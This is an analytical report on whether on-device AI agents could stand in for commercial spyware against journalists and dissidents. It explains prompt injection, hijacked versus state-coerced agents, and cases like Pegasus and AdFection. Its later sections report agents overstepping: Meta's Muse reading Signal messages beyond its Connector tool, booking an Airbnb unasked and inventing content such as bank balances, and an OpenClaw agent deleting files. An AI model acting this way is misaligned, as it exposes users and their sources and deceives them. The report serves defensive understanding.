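# On-device AI agents and state surveillance of journalists, dissidents and other people at risk

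## Spyware, AI agents and the claim that one could replace the other

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for secretly reading a target's phone or computer. States have used it against journalists, activists, lawyers and opposition politicians. Over the past two years or so, phone and computer makers have begun building AI agents into their devices. These assistants read a person's messages, mail and calendar with the person's permission and act on what they find. Spyware and agents have different purposes and buyers, but they read much of the same material. This overlap raises the question of whether a state that wants a reporter's messages would still need spyware if the reporter's phone already runs an agent that reads them.

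The answer depends on which part of the spyware one has in mind, so it helps to start with the parts.

### What a government buys

Amnesty International defines spyware as software that gives its operator covert access to information on a target's device. The main components of the commercial systems that governments buy are exploits, an implant and back-end servers.

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access that the device's owner never granted. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an attacker normally needs a chain of exploits. A full chain that works against the latest devices can sell for millions of euros. Some attacks require the target to act, typically by opening a link, but a zero-click attack requires no action and often uses a flaw in a messaging app. Even an up-to-date phone can be vulnerable, because some exploits use flaws that the software's developer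 does not yet know about.

Once the exploit has done its work, the implant runs on the device. It collects data, can switch on the microphone and camera, and uploads the results to servers that gather and analyse them. (Amnesty also calls the implant a "spyware agent", an unlucky name now that "agent" usually means an AI assistant.)

If a phone already has an AI agent with legitimate access to the user's messages, an attacker might be able to get them through the agent without paying for an exploit chain.

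### How an agent comes to read the messages

An on-device agent is an AI assistant that has standing access to a person's phone or computer and can act across apps. The AI model behind it doesn't have to run on the device. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about unapproved agents on company machines, describes programs that run on the device with the user's privileges and call models that may run elsewhere.

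In *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green gives the example of an agent arranging a business dinner for six. The agent gathers the relevant text messages and calendar entries and puts them, with the request, into the context window of a large language model, a statistical program that generates text by predicting the next word. The context window is the text the model processes when it produces an answer. From the messages, the model infers who is in town and that a guest called Mike is allergic to Szechuan peppercorns. It then calls tools, which are functions that let it search for a restaurant and write and send the calendar invitations. Permissions determine which apps and tools it can use.

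Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes kept from one task to the next. Green points out that an agent could search the message database for each request, or read messages continuously and store any facts that look useful. The user might not notice the difference, but continuous reading creates a file of sensitive information, which could include Mike's affair as well as his allergy.

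Encryption does not prevent any of this. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that with end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message and the recipient's device unscrambles it with a secret key stored there. The messaging company's servers pass along only the scrambled version, so neither the company nor anyone tapping the network can read the message. But it has to exist unscrambled on both phones for people to read it, so its confidentiality depends on those phones being secure. An implant can read the unscrambled message there without breaking any encryption, and so can an agent with access to the screen or the messaging app.

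### Signal's argument

Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the nonprofit encrypted messaging app that many journalists use, have pressed this point hardest. Whittaker, Signal's president, and Tiwari, its vice president of strategy and global affairs, made their case in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025. They argued that a secure app relies on a neutral operating system, one that manages memory, files and the screen without monitoring what they contain. An agent in the operating system ends that neutrality because it observes and records what the user does across all apps. If the operating system can capture a message before encryption or after decryption, the app cannot keep that message private, however it is designed. Whittaker and Tiwari call this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the app.

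Whittaker also explained in her part of the talk why agents use so much data. In Learning Library's transcript, *Velvet Glove Coup*, she describes a loop of perception, planning and action. The system reads the screen or draws data from apps, a model interprets the data and chooses the next step, and the system carries it out, often without asking. Limiting what the agent can see makes it less capable. Making it ask permission at every step defeats its purpose, since booking a single trip from Paris to Berlin might involve hundreds of operations on bank, calendar and airline accounts. On this account, agents almost require broad access to work as intended.

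Their main example was Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database. Signal had already started blocking it, as *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) announced that May. By then, Microsoft had delayed Recall's release, made it opt-in and put it behind a biometric login. Tiwari granted that these changes make the data very hard to reach on a locked, encrypted machine, but said malware running while the owner is logged in could still extract it.

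Whittaker was blunter in interviews. She told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security*, that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and said "that access is an attack vector". The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* reports that she said at Davos in January 2026 that a system with such deep permissions "can be hijacked", and that Signal's encryption "no longer matters" if an attacker only has to hijack the agent's context window.

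Whittaker often says that agents have "root" access, the deepest level of permission on a computer. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) transcribes a July 2025 conversation in which she said she was using the word colloquially and that not all such systems technically have root access. Encryption also still matters when an agent is present. It keeps messages from the messaging company, from anyone who breaches the company's servers and from anyone listening on the network, which is a large part of why states attack phones. The narrower claim that can be defended is that encryption doesn't protect messages from spyware or an agent that can read them on the phone, and that agents bring this exposure to phones that have no spyware.

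Companies dispute how far even that goes. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, told Nolan's readers in effect that the choice is theirs, because its AI features start only when someone uses them and its assistant cannot read messages unless a user sends them to it. That answer is reasonable for an assistant inside one chat app, but it does not address an operating system that reads the screen. By November 2026, both Google and Apple had released features that can do this, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). Signal responded by extending its screenshot blocking to phones.

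### Couldn't the other person always leak it?

One reply to Signal is that private messages were never safe from the person at the other end. Martin Shelton, who advises reporters on digital security at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, made this point in 2026 about a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read and send Apple messages. He said a contact using Signal or any other encrypted app could just as easily take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider. He called this a problem of human trust more than of technology, one that "has always been there", though he thought AI amplifies it. Signal's help page *Screen Security* also says that blocking screenshots on one's own phone does not block them on the other person's.

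The reply is correct about encryption. Knodel and colleagues agree that no technology can let people read their messages and also stop them from showing those messages to others. But they add that a friend who shows someone a letter has to decide to do it, while a phone can automatically send readable copies of messages to a third party, which an average user would struggle to notice. A reporter can judge a source's discretion much more easily than the settings on the source's phone, which the source may never have looked at.

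The fact that correspondents could always leak messages does not refute Signal's concern, but it does show that removing an agent from a reporter's phone solves at most half of the problem, because messages can still leak from the other person's end.

### A way in, a store and a cheap reader

People arguing about agents and surveillance tend to conflate three effects, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others. The effects correspond fairly well to the parts of a spyware system.

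An AI agent can give an attacker a way in, as an exploit does for spyware. The technique that worries people is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model processes the user's request and the contents of an incoming email as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell which to act on. Green (2026), citing the programmer Simon Willison, describes this as dangerous when a system has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. An agent that reads and replies to incoming messages meets all three conditions. Green wrote that, as of June 2026, simple injections still commonly worked on even leading models, and that OpenAI had just introduced a mode restricting ChatGPT's web searches because of the risk that it might upload a user's documents.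 Researchers' demonstrations and vendors' precautions are good evidence of the weakness, but they don't show whether states use it against reporters. Hijacking an agent also gives an attacker less than an implant would, at least at first, because the attacker can reach only what the agent has permission to access.

An agent may also keep chats, memories, screen captures, indexes and logs. These agent records contain data that an implant would otherwise have to collect itself, and anyone who obtains them does not need to trick the agent. Keeping the records on the device offers only limited protection. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026), both at Google, argue that on-device processing limits remote exposure but does not establish privacy once an assistant combines data from many apps and retains what it derives from them.

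CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an agent that people install themselves, reachable over the public internet. Some had no login and gave access to full conversation histories. In one case a stranger could have linked a new device to the owner's Signal account and read the messages. These cases show how much information one agent can accumulate in one place, but they were careless installations by enthusiasts and are little evidence of how well Apple or Google guard their own assistants.

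AI can also make it cheaper to read through a person's data, the job done in a spyware system by the servers that sort what the implant sends back. Green raised this in an earlier post, *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), which asks readers to consider how much time and money the police could save by putting questions to a person's agent, such as whether its owner might be cheating on taxes. A state can also run its own model over the contents of a seized phone, telephone company records, or data collected by ordinary spyware, so avoiding every AI product does not protect a dissident from this kind of analysis. It could also make spyware more useful to a government. The evidence consists mostly of arguments about cost, which bear on how many people a state can afford to watch but are little help in judging whether a particular phone is safe.

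### Hijacked agents and coerced agents

A state can turn someone's agent against them by hijacking it or coercing it. A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has made act against its user, for instance by prompt injection. A coerced agent is one that a state or another authority has turned against its user through the company that makes it, through its supplier, or through compelled access to the device. Compelled access includes access gained by legal order or physical force, but not by hacking.

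Green (2026) makes much the same division by listing an agent's possible adversaries: the companies that design it, the strangers whose messages it reads, and the user's own government. He notes that British law already allows ministers to demand that providers alter their systems. In his view, the difference between a helpful private agent and a government spy "comes down mainly to a matter of prompting", with perhaps some further training of the model. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which presents an open agent framework, similarly acknowledges that its own components for accessing email, messages and health data could be used for surveillance or stalking if someone deployed the agent without the user's informed consent.

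People often get an agent from a deployer, such as an employer, school or government agency, rather than from its maker. The deployer sets the agent's standing instructions and can add a second purpose that the user never sees. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) demonstrates how easily a commercial agent can be configured to do this. It also describes hypothetical cases in which governments offer residents agents that watch for dissent or check immigration status. The paper reported no known real cases as of June 2026.

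Hijacking and coercion require different defences. Training a model so well that planted text never fooled it would greatly help against hijacking, but it would not prevent coercion, because a coerced agent follows instructions from a party it was designed to take instructions from. Coercion is limited first by how much data the agent collects and keeps, and then by the law and the vendor's willingness to resist an order. Fighting every order in court would not protect the agent from being hijacked by a malicious email.

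All of this most affects people at risk, meaning those a state has reason to target for their work, views or contacts. Journalists, activists, lawyers and opposition politicians are the standard examples. The definition also covers many people who would not describe themselves as at risk, such as a reporter's source in a ministry or the sister of an exiled activist. They may have taken no precautions, although their phones also hold their conversations with the reporter or activist.

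## What commercial spyware collects, how it arrives and whom it hits

How much of spyware's work an AI agent could take over depends on what spyware does. Most of the public evidence concerns four products. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, and the Intellexa group of companies sells Predator. Paragon, founded in Israel, sells Graphite, and Candiru, also founded in Israel, sells a product that researchers usually call Candiru's spyware. Researchers know these products from infected devices, captured code and leaked sales documents, so the products may collect more than researchers have documented.

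### What the implants collect

Pegasus lets its operators read messages, track a phone's location and switch on its microphone and cameras, according to AP's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). In EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026), the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group that examines phones, says this kind of spyware can access everything on a device, including contacts, photos, app data and other files, and can secretly record the screen.

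In 2021 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, recovered a copy of Candiru's Windows spyware from a politically active victim in Western Europe. It found that the spyware could copy files, take passwords saved in web browsers and export messages stored by the desktop version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Microsoft analysed the same code and found that it could also send messages from the victim's email and social media accounts. An operator could therefore write to the victim's contacts as the victim, which is much closer to what an AI agent does than to wiretapping.

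Predator's documented functions focus more on audio. Cisco's research group Talos examined the Android version in *Mercenary Mayhem* (2023) and found that it recorded phone calls, internet calls and sound from the microphone. It also collected data from Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, and could hide apps from the phone's owner.

Paragon's Graphite seems narrower. The company has reportedly presented it as a way into messaging apps without taking over the whole phone. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) reports signs on Android phones in Italy that attackers had loaded Graphite into WhatsApp and other apps. This limit may not protect a reporter much, because messaging apps hold most of what a state would want to read.

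These functions require different degrees of control over the device. A phone runs each app in a sandbox, a closed space from which the app cannot read other apps' data. An app also needs the user's permission to use the microphone, location, contacts or photos. An app granted all these permissions can collect a great deal without any exploit. Reading another app's stored messages, taking saved passwords or hiding a recording from the user normally requires higher privileges, which spyware gains by exploiting further flaws. Candiru's Windows spyware used two such flaws, which Microsoft patched in July 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of Citizen Lab's work.

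Many phone implants vanish when the phone restarts, and the operator then has to infect it again to regain access. But Citizen Lab found in 2021 that Predator could survive an iPhone restart.

### Advertisements that infect a device

For some time, infection by advertisement was known mainly from spyware vendors' own documents. CyberInsider reported that leaked Intellexa documents described a system called Aladdin, which would infect a phone when its owner merely viewed an ad. In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* gave the first public technical evidence that attackers had infected real targets this way, a technique Citizen Lab calls "AdFection".

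The technique depends on the split-second auctions through which companies sell most targeted online ads. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* explains that the auction system broadcasts a vast amount of information about people and their devices, which recipients can use to infer people's interests, habits and movements. A company that takes part in these auctions can therefore learn about individuals as well as show them ads.

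Discover-Tech, an Israeli company, presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, but Citizen Lab found no evidence that it did any legitimate advertising. Its platform, Controlium, let spyware companies profile and identify millions of people and then infect chosen individuals through an ad. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that Candiru contracted with Discover-Tech to use the platform. Discover-Tech sold the delivery system, and Candiru sold the implant (the spyware installed on the device). Smalley attributes call recording and message copying to Controlium itself, but Citizen Lab describes it as a delivery platform, so the implants it delivered more likely performed those functions. Discover-Tech's shareholders included a firm linked to the person who managed the corporate network of Intellexa, another spyware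 company.

Citizen Lab studied about four billion records of Discover-Tech's ad placements. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, gives a more exact figure of 3.77 billion impressions, or single showings of an ad, that the company bid on in four months across almost 200,000 apps and sites. Some of those bids may not have won, and most people who saw a Discover-Tech ad were not infected, because infection was for selected targets. Citizen Lab found that the ads made millions of devices contact Candiru's servers, probably for large-scale tracking and reconnaissance.

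The best-documented targets worked at Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that attackers had infected devices there with Candiru's spyware. Smalley writes that devices used by at least 45 journalists were infected, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) notes that the figure is for devices targeted in 2024 and 2025, not confirmed infections. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) also refers to targeting in its headline, and calls on Israeli and other authorities to investigate.

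Confiant, an advertising security company that ran a parallel investigation, found signs that the ads had appeared on networks of the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court. But Citizen Lab did not say how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised.

Google and other major platforms blocked Discover-Tech after the research. Google had listed the company as a vendor since 2020, and Rijo reports that IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, had approved it for just as long. The block applies only to one company and doesn't change how the auctions work. Citizen Lab wants ad companies to vet and audit their partners regularly, and to hold those partners responsible for their own suppliers.

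A careful journalist's usual precautions, such as distrusting links and attachments, would not have helped against an infected ad. Online advertising was useful to attackers, though it was not built to deliver spyware, because it already reached nearly every phone and carried data about the people holding them. A widely installed assistant would attract attackers for the same two reasons. They might not be able to exploit it as easily, because nobody sells places inside a phone maker's assistant the way ad space is sold to ad companies at auction.

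### An app that asked for permission

The makers of UltraMob, a spyware system for Android phones and iPhones, relied much more on their targets' cooperation. In *UltraMob* (2026), the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno traces the system to web addresses imitating Italian phone companies such as TIM, Vodafone and WindTre. The earliest of these addresses appeared in November 2025. The group links part of this infrastructure to Robco SpA, a spyware vendor that nobody had publicly identified before.

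TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* reports that Android users got the app from phishing sites, not Google's official store. The iPhone version, MySupport, was in Apple's own store for about six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). Osservatorio Nessuno thinks the operators probably used a small company, since dissolved, to pass Apple's checks on developers.

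The MySupport app offered to map nearby cell towers, measure connection speed and test call quality. *UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the app used such features as reasons to ask for access. It asked for the microphone to run a sound test, and for contacts and photos to delete duplicates. Paganini adds that the spyware could track users and, on some iPhones, read WhatsApp.

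An iPhone update blocks only the spyware's access to WhatsApp data. Ordinary apps aren't supposed to read that data, so Apple could treat the access as a fault and fix it for everyone. But the user had agreed to share the microphone, location, contacts and photos, and iPhones allow an app to use what the user has permitted, so there was no flaw to patch. Apple could only take down the app. *Italy Finds Spyware Behind Fake Support Texts* (Teige, 2026) reports that Apple did so on October 7, six days after it received the warning.

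Of the cases here, UltraMob most closely resembles a hijacked agent, because it got most of its access through permissions the user had granted. But its makers built it to spy, and it requested those permissions under false pretenses. A hijacked agent would already have permissions that its user had granted for legitimate reasons, and these would often be much broader than a network utility could plausibly request.

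It is unclear how much harm UltraMob did. The researchers found no victims. Teige reports that Italy's public-sector cybersecurity team saw text messages spreading UltraMob in the week from November 28 to December 4, well after Apple removed the app. The team's bulletin does not give the number of recipients.

### Flaws that already had a fix

Government hackers can also attack phones through flaws that developers have already patched. In 2024 Google's Threat Analysis Group described hackers who had compromised Mongolian government websites to attack visitors' phones this way. Google linked them to APT29, which Western governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers' exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that Intellexa and NSO had used before developers knew of the flaws.

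An exploit can still work against phones that haven't been updated since the fix came out. Prompt updating therefore stops some state attacks, but not those that use flaws the developer hasn't found. Slow updating also complicates the comparison with hijacking an agent, because a state may not need a new zero-click exploit costing millions to read someone's messages. If the target has an old phone, an exploit for a flaw that has since been fixed may be enough.

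### A member of parliament and a university rector

Stelios Kouloglou is a Greek investigative journalist who sat in the European Parliament from 2015 to 2024. In 2022 he became a substitute member of the PEGA committee, which the parliament had set up to investigate Pegasus and similar spyware in Europe. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) found that someone hacked his phone with Pegasus while he served on the committee, and that the attackers could have accessed confidential documents and the committee's deliberations.

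Baack (2026), in *Ausschussmitglied mehrfach mit Pegasus-Software infiziert*, dates the first infection to October 21, 2022, when the committee was working hard on its draft report, and the second to March 6 and 7, 2023, when Kouloglou was contributing to discussions of the final report. Kouloglou said he had not even clicked on a misleading link. He told CyberScoop that he had tested his phone before joining the committee and did not think anyone would dare to infect it afterwards, given the scandal that would follow.

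He learned otherwise only after asking Citizen Lab to examine the phone in May 2026, more than three years after the second infection. Citizen Lab did not name a customer, but it found the same Apple account behind infections of seven Russian and Belarusian journalists and activists, which suggests that a single operator attacked all of them. Kouloglou's phone seems to have been infected in both Belgium and Greece, so that operator may have had a licence covering several European countries.

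The Serbian cases are more recent and form part of a larger wave. Students have led protests there since November 2024, when a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad and killed 16 people. Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, supported them and resisted government pressure to end their blockades of university buildings. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected his phone in 2026. Mašina's *Rektor Đokić i Tužilaštvo na meti špijunskog softvera* (2026) reports that the attack was zero-click. Police had already raided his offices in March and taken computers and servers, according to Smalley's *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (2026).

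The same investigation covers Rade Bajić, who worked on a corruption case against government officials for Serbia's organised crime prosecutor. The evidence in his case is weaker. Apple sent him a threat notification, which warns users that someone has probably targeted them with commercial spyware, but Citizen Lab was still examining his phone in October.

Serbian authorities did not immediately comment on the October findings and have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. NSO has long said that it sells to government agencies to fight serious crime and terrorism. Since only states and their agencies can buy Pegasus, its presence on a rector's phone points to a government, and the choice of targets points to one with an interest in Serbian politics. This circumstantial evidence is strong, but it does not identify the agency that gave the order.

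### What these cases can and cannot show

A confirmed infection is good evidence about one phone but much weaker evidence of how common spyware is, because investigators don't choose phones at random. In the Serbian wave, for example, twelve people contacted SHARE in August 2026 after receiving Apple's warnings. Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on one of their phones. The other eleven people had only the warning, and SHARE presumed their phones were infected. Two more people had NoviSpy, Android spyware that someone has to install with the phone in hand. This brought the number of known targets to at least 14, and by October it was at least 15.

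The Pegasus and NoviSpy cases came to light in different ways, so those figures don't show that Pegasus is several times more common in Serbia. Apple warned twelve iPhone owners, who then came forward. No comparable warning seems to have led to the discovery of the NoviSpy cases. Police had confiscated one victim's phone while questioning him. In the other case, SHARE's investigators found the spyware after a pro-government television channel had read out the person's private Viber messages live. An Android user whose messages had not been broadcast would have had less reason to ask for a check.

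Who appears in these samples also depends partly on who asks for help. Reporters, politicians and organised activists tend to know that such laboratories exist, but a ministry clerk who once spoke to a reporter probably does not, and might be afraid to ask. In 2022, Citizen Lab worked with Catalan civil society groups to identify at least 65 people whom attackers had targeted or infected, including legislators, jurists and members of the European Parliament, according to its *Candiru* page. That number shows a broad campaign against a political movement, but the groups probably looked first among people they knew.

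Some evidence doesn't depend on victims coming forward. In 2021, Microsoft observed at least 100 victims of Candiru's spyware in ten countries and territories, including Spain and Singapore. Among them were human rights defenders, dissidents, journalists, activists and politicians. The advertising records behind AdFection also cover devices whose owners never suspected anything. But evidence that covers more devices usually reveals less about each one. Ad records can show that an advertisement reached a network, but not whether anything happened to the phones on it.

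The cases show that attackers have used this spyware against the people described earlier as at risk, including people with some official protection, and that they could do it without the target making a mistake. A reporter can't use these cases to estimate the odds of being next. A clean test result also doesn't prove that someone is safe. Kouloglou's tests before he joined the committee were clean, but he was attacked later.

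### Six functions to check

Comparing agents with spyware on each of six functions is more useful than comparing them with spyware as a whole. Even the four main spyware products differ, so a general comparison invites vague answers.

| Function | Question to ask of any tool | What the spyware cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can an operator get at a chosen person's device from a distance, and does that person have to do anything? | Pegasus and Candiru's spyware have arrived without a click. UltraMob needed its target to install an app. NoviSpy needed the phone itself. |
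| Stored data | What can the operator copy that is already on the device? | Messages from encrypted apps, contacts, photos, files and saved passwords. |
| Live sensing | Can the operator listen, watch or follow the person as things happen? | Microphone, camera, calls, location and screen. |
| Persistence | How long does access last, and does it survive a restart? | Predator has survived restarts on iPhones. Many implants do not, and their operators must infect the phone again. |
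| Secrecy | Would the person notice, at the time or later? | Kouloglou's two infections remained unknown for more than three years. |
| Remote control | Can the operator give new orders, or act as the user? | Operators of Pegasus can switch on sensors when they choose. Candiru's Windows spyware could send messages from the victim's accounts. |

Spyware can have some of these functions without the others. UltraMob had live sensing on any iPhone whose owner granted it microphone access, but could read WhatsApp on only some of those phones. Graphite may have been designed to reach only a few apps, and those apps contain a journalist's conversations with sources. A score that adds up the functions would be misleading, because the importance of each depends on what the person has to hide and from whom. An activist planning a meeting may worry most about live location, while someone who leaked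 a document last year has more to fear from stored messages, since a single copy of them could identify the leaker.

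## What an on-device agent can already see and do

AI assistants vary at least as much as spyware products do. Some look at the screen only when the user asks a question, while others keep working after the user has put the phone away. How much an assistant exposes its user depends on what it reads, when it acts without asking, and what it stores. Vendors' documentation of these behaviors ranges from good to almost nonexistent.

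### Siri AI on Apple devices

Apple released Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, to the public on September 14, 2026, according to its list of announcements. Introducing the assistant in June, Apple (2026) said it could find things in a user's messages, emails and photos. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the search index on Apple devices. Its Onscreen Awareness feature lets it answer questions about whatever is on the screen. In Apple's example, a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner asks Siri what to bring, then adds a recipe to the Notes app.

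Siri AI usually starts only when the user speaks, presses a button or swipes. But proofreading runs automatically as the user types, including in most third-party apps. Siri can also draft messages in the style the user normally uses with each recipient, including punctuation. Apple's announcement does not specify which actions need the user's confirmation.

Apple says the search index works entirely on the device. Siri's models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says don't store personal data or reveal it to anyone, including Apple. But the user's conversations with Siri sync between devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so a record of them leaves the phone. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27*, Bloomberg reported before the release that users would be able to keep these conversations for 30 days, a year or forever.

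Where Siri's largest models run is less clear. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites reports that Apple derived the largest from a version of Google's Gemini, and that some processing might happen in Google's data centres. Until outsiders can inspect that arrangement, users largely have to rely on Apple's assurances that it is secure. Matthew Green raises a more basic problem in *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents*. Protected servers can keep data private if the assistant only summarises messages. An assistant that searches the web and writes to other people can itself disclose information, so privacy then depends on what it includes in those searches and messages.

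The only iPhones that can run Siri AI are the 15 Pro models and the iPhone 16 or later. Apple said in June that it would not initially offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China while it dealt with regulators there. An activist in Beijing may therefore not have Siri AI on their own phone, but a cousin in Toronto could well have it.

### Gemini on Android phones

Google publishes much more about what its assistant keeps. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data that Gemini's mobile apps may collect. If the user connects Google's mail, file and photo services, Gemini can search those too.

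Google's counterpart to Onscreen Awareness is Intelligent Screen Context, which works only in English. According to Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app*, it lets Gemini decide during a conversation whether it needs to look at the screen. Users can turn it off. Gemini can also operate some Android apps, to book a taxi for instance, and it takes screenshots as it does so, which can include anything the app displays. Google's reviewers may see these screenshots if the user has left the "Keep activity" setting on.

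Users can choose how often Gemini asks for permission, from every time to never again. On some Pixel phones, Gemini can call businesses, but the user has to approve the information it will share first. Google still tells people to supervise Gemini closely because it might unexpectedly make purchases or share data with third parties.

With Keep activity on, Google saves chats, uploads and shared screens for 18 months by default, though the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Turning the setting off cuts this to 72 hours. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but that helps less if a chat names a reporter's source.

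Disconnecting an app from Gemini does not delete what Gemini has already saved from it. When a user assigns Gemini a task, it may use a remote browser and a remote computer, which keep their own data, including the cookies that hold the user's website logins. Deleting the chat history does not delete this data, so the user has to clear it separately.

The biggest gap in Google's documentation concerns notifications. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that Gemini has no access by default to notifications or to the text inside secure messaging apps. But a user can let it read, summarise and answer notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal, through its Utilities feature. EFF found no explanation of what Google collects from these notifications, and Google's reply to its questions was too general to help. EFF did this work before Siri AI came out, and at least one of its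 findings, that Gemini stores chats forever by default, is out of date.

Signal also lacks this information. In *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026), Whittaker complains that Signal cannot protect its users properly without better technical documentation of how the agents work. If the developers of an encrypted messaging app can't tell what an operating system's assistant reads, a reporter has little chance of finding out from the settings menu.

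### Recall and Copilot on Windows

Microsoft's Recall, the screenshot feature that Signal's leaders criticised, records continuously once the user turns it on. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 but postponed it after security researchers showed how easily other programs could read its database. The company released a redesigned version in April 2025.

Recall is more of an archive than an agent, because it doesn't act on what it stores. For some people at risk, an archive may be the bigger problem, because it can keep a message that the sender later deleted. This can happen if the message was on the screen when Recall took a snapshot and the app did not block it.

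Microsoft's Copilot agents can take actions. Whittaker has called them a backdoor, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. That word usually means a hidden way in, so it fits poorly for a product that Microsoft advertises, but her argument about agents and encryption does not depend on it.

### Agents that work while the user is away

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. It runs in Meta's cloud, and people reach it through an app, the web or WhatsApp, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta says each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server. This report still counts Muse as an on-device agent because it can have standing access to the user's phone or Mac.

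Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Meta tries to control Muse. Muse suggests an action, and a separate check called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A user can let Muse read a service without letting it change anything, or limit a permission to a single transaction. Meta's executives said they had avoided asking for approval too often because people start approving constant requests by reflex. They are probably right, but this leaves Sentinel to determine which actions are sensitive. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one Meta employee complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

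OpenAI's Dots are a rival product. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) groups them with Muse as "always-on" agents. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using the accounts the user connects.

People can also install an agent themselves. The best-known is OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, whose exposed control panels were described earlier. What it reads and keeps depends on how its owner sets it up, so its risks are hard to describe in general. Even experts can have trouble with it. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac.

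### How Muse read Signal messages

The clearest public case of an agent reading an encrypted messaging app came from Meta's staff. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One employee wrote that Muse, running on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She said she had "definitely" not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

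Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to try to reproduce this. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which are meant to help people with disabilities use their computers. Both times Muse bypassed its "Connector" tool, through which users link apps to it, and relied on permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

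A Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. He added that many of the messages that alarmed employees were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. Meta gave more detail in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), saying that Android users have to opt in to notification access, which any app can request, and that Mac users have to confirm their choice a second time in the settings. Meta also said that its employees test versions of Muse that the public does not have.

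Hallucination cannot explain the tests, in which Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages, but it could plausibly explain some of the posts. In one, an employee reported that a chat about fishing weather suddenly included two bank balances. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be making up things to tell them.

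Meta's position on permission is stronger than the headlines suggest, because nobody has shown that Muse got past a permission the user had refused. The employees and the company disagree about whether notification access was on by default, and a difference between the test and public versions might account for that. But the tests show that someone can agree to notification access during setup, or to accessibility access on a Mac, without realising that this includes Signal messages. The reporter's consent does little to protect a source named in those messages.

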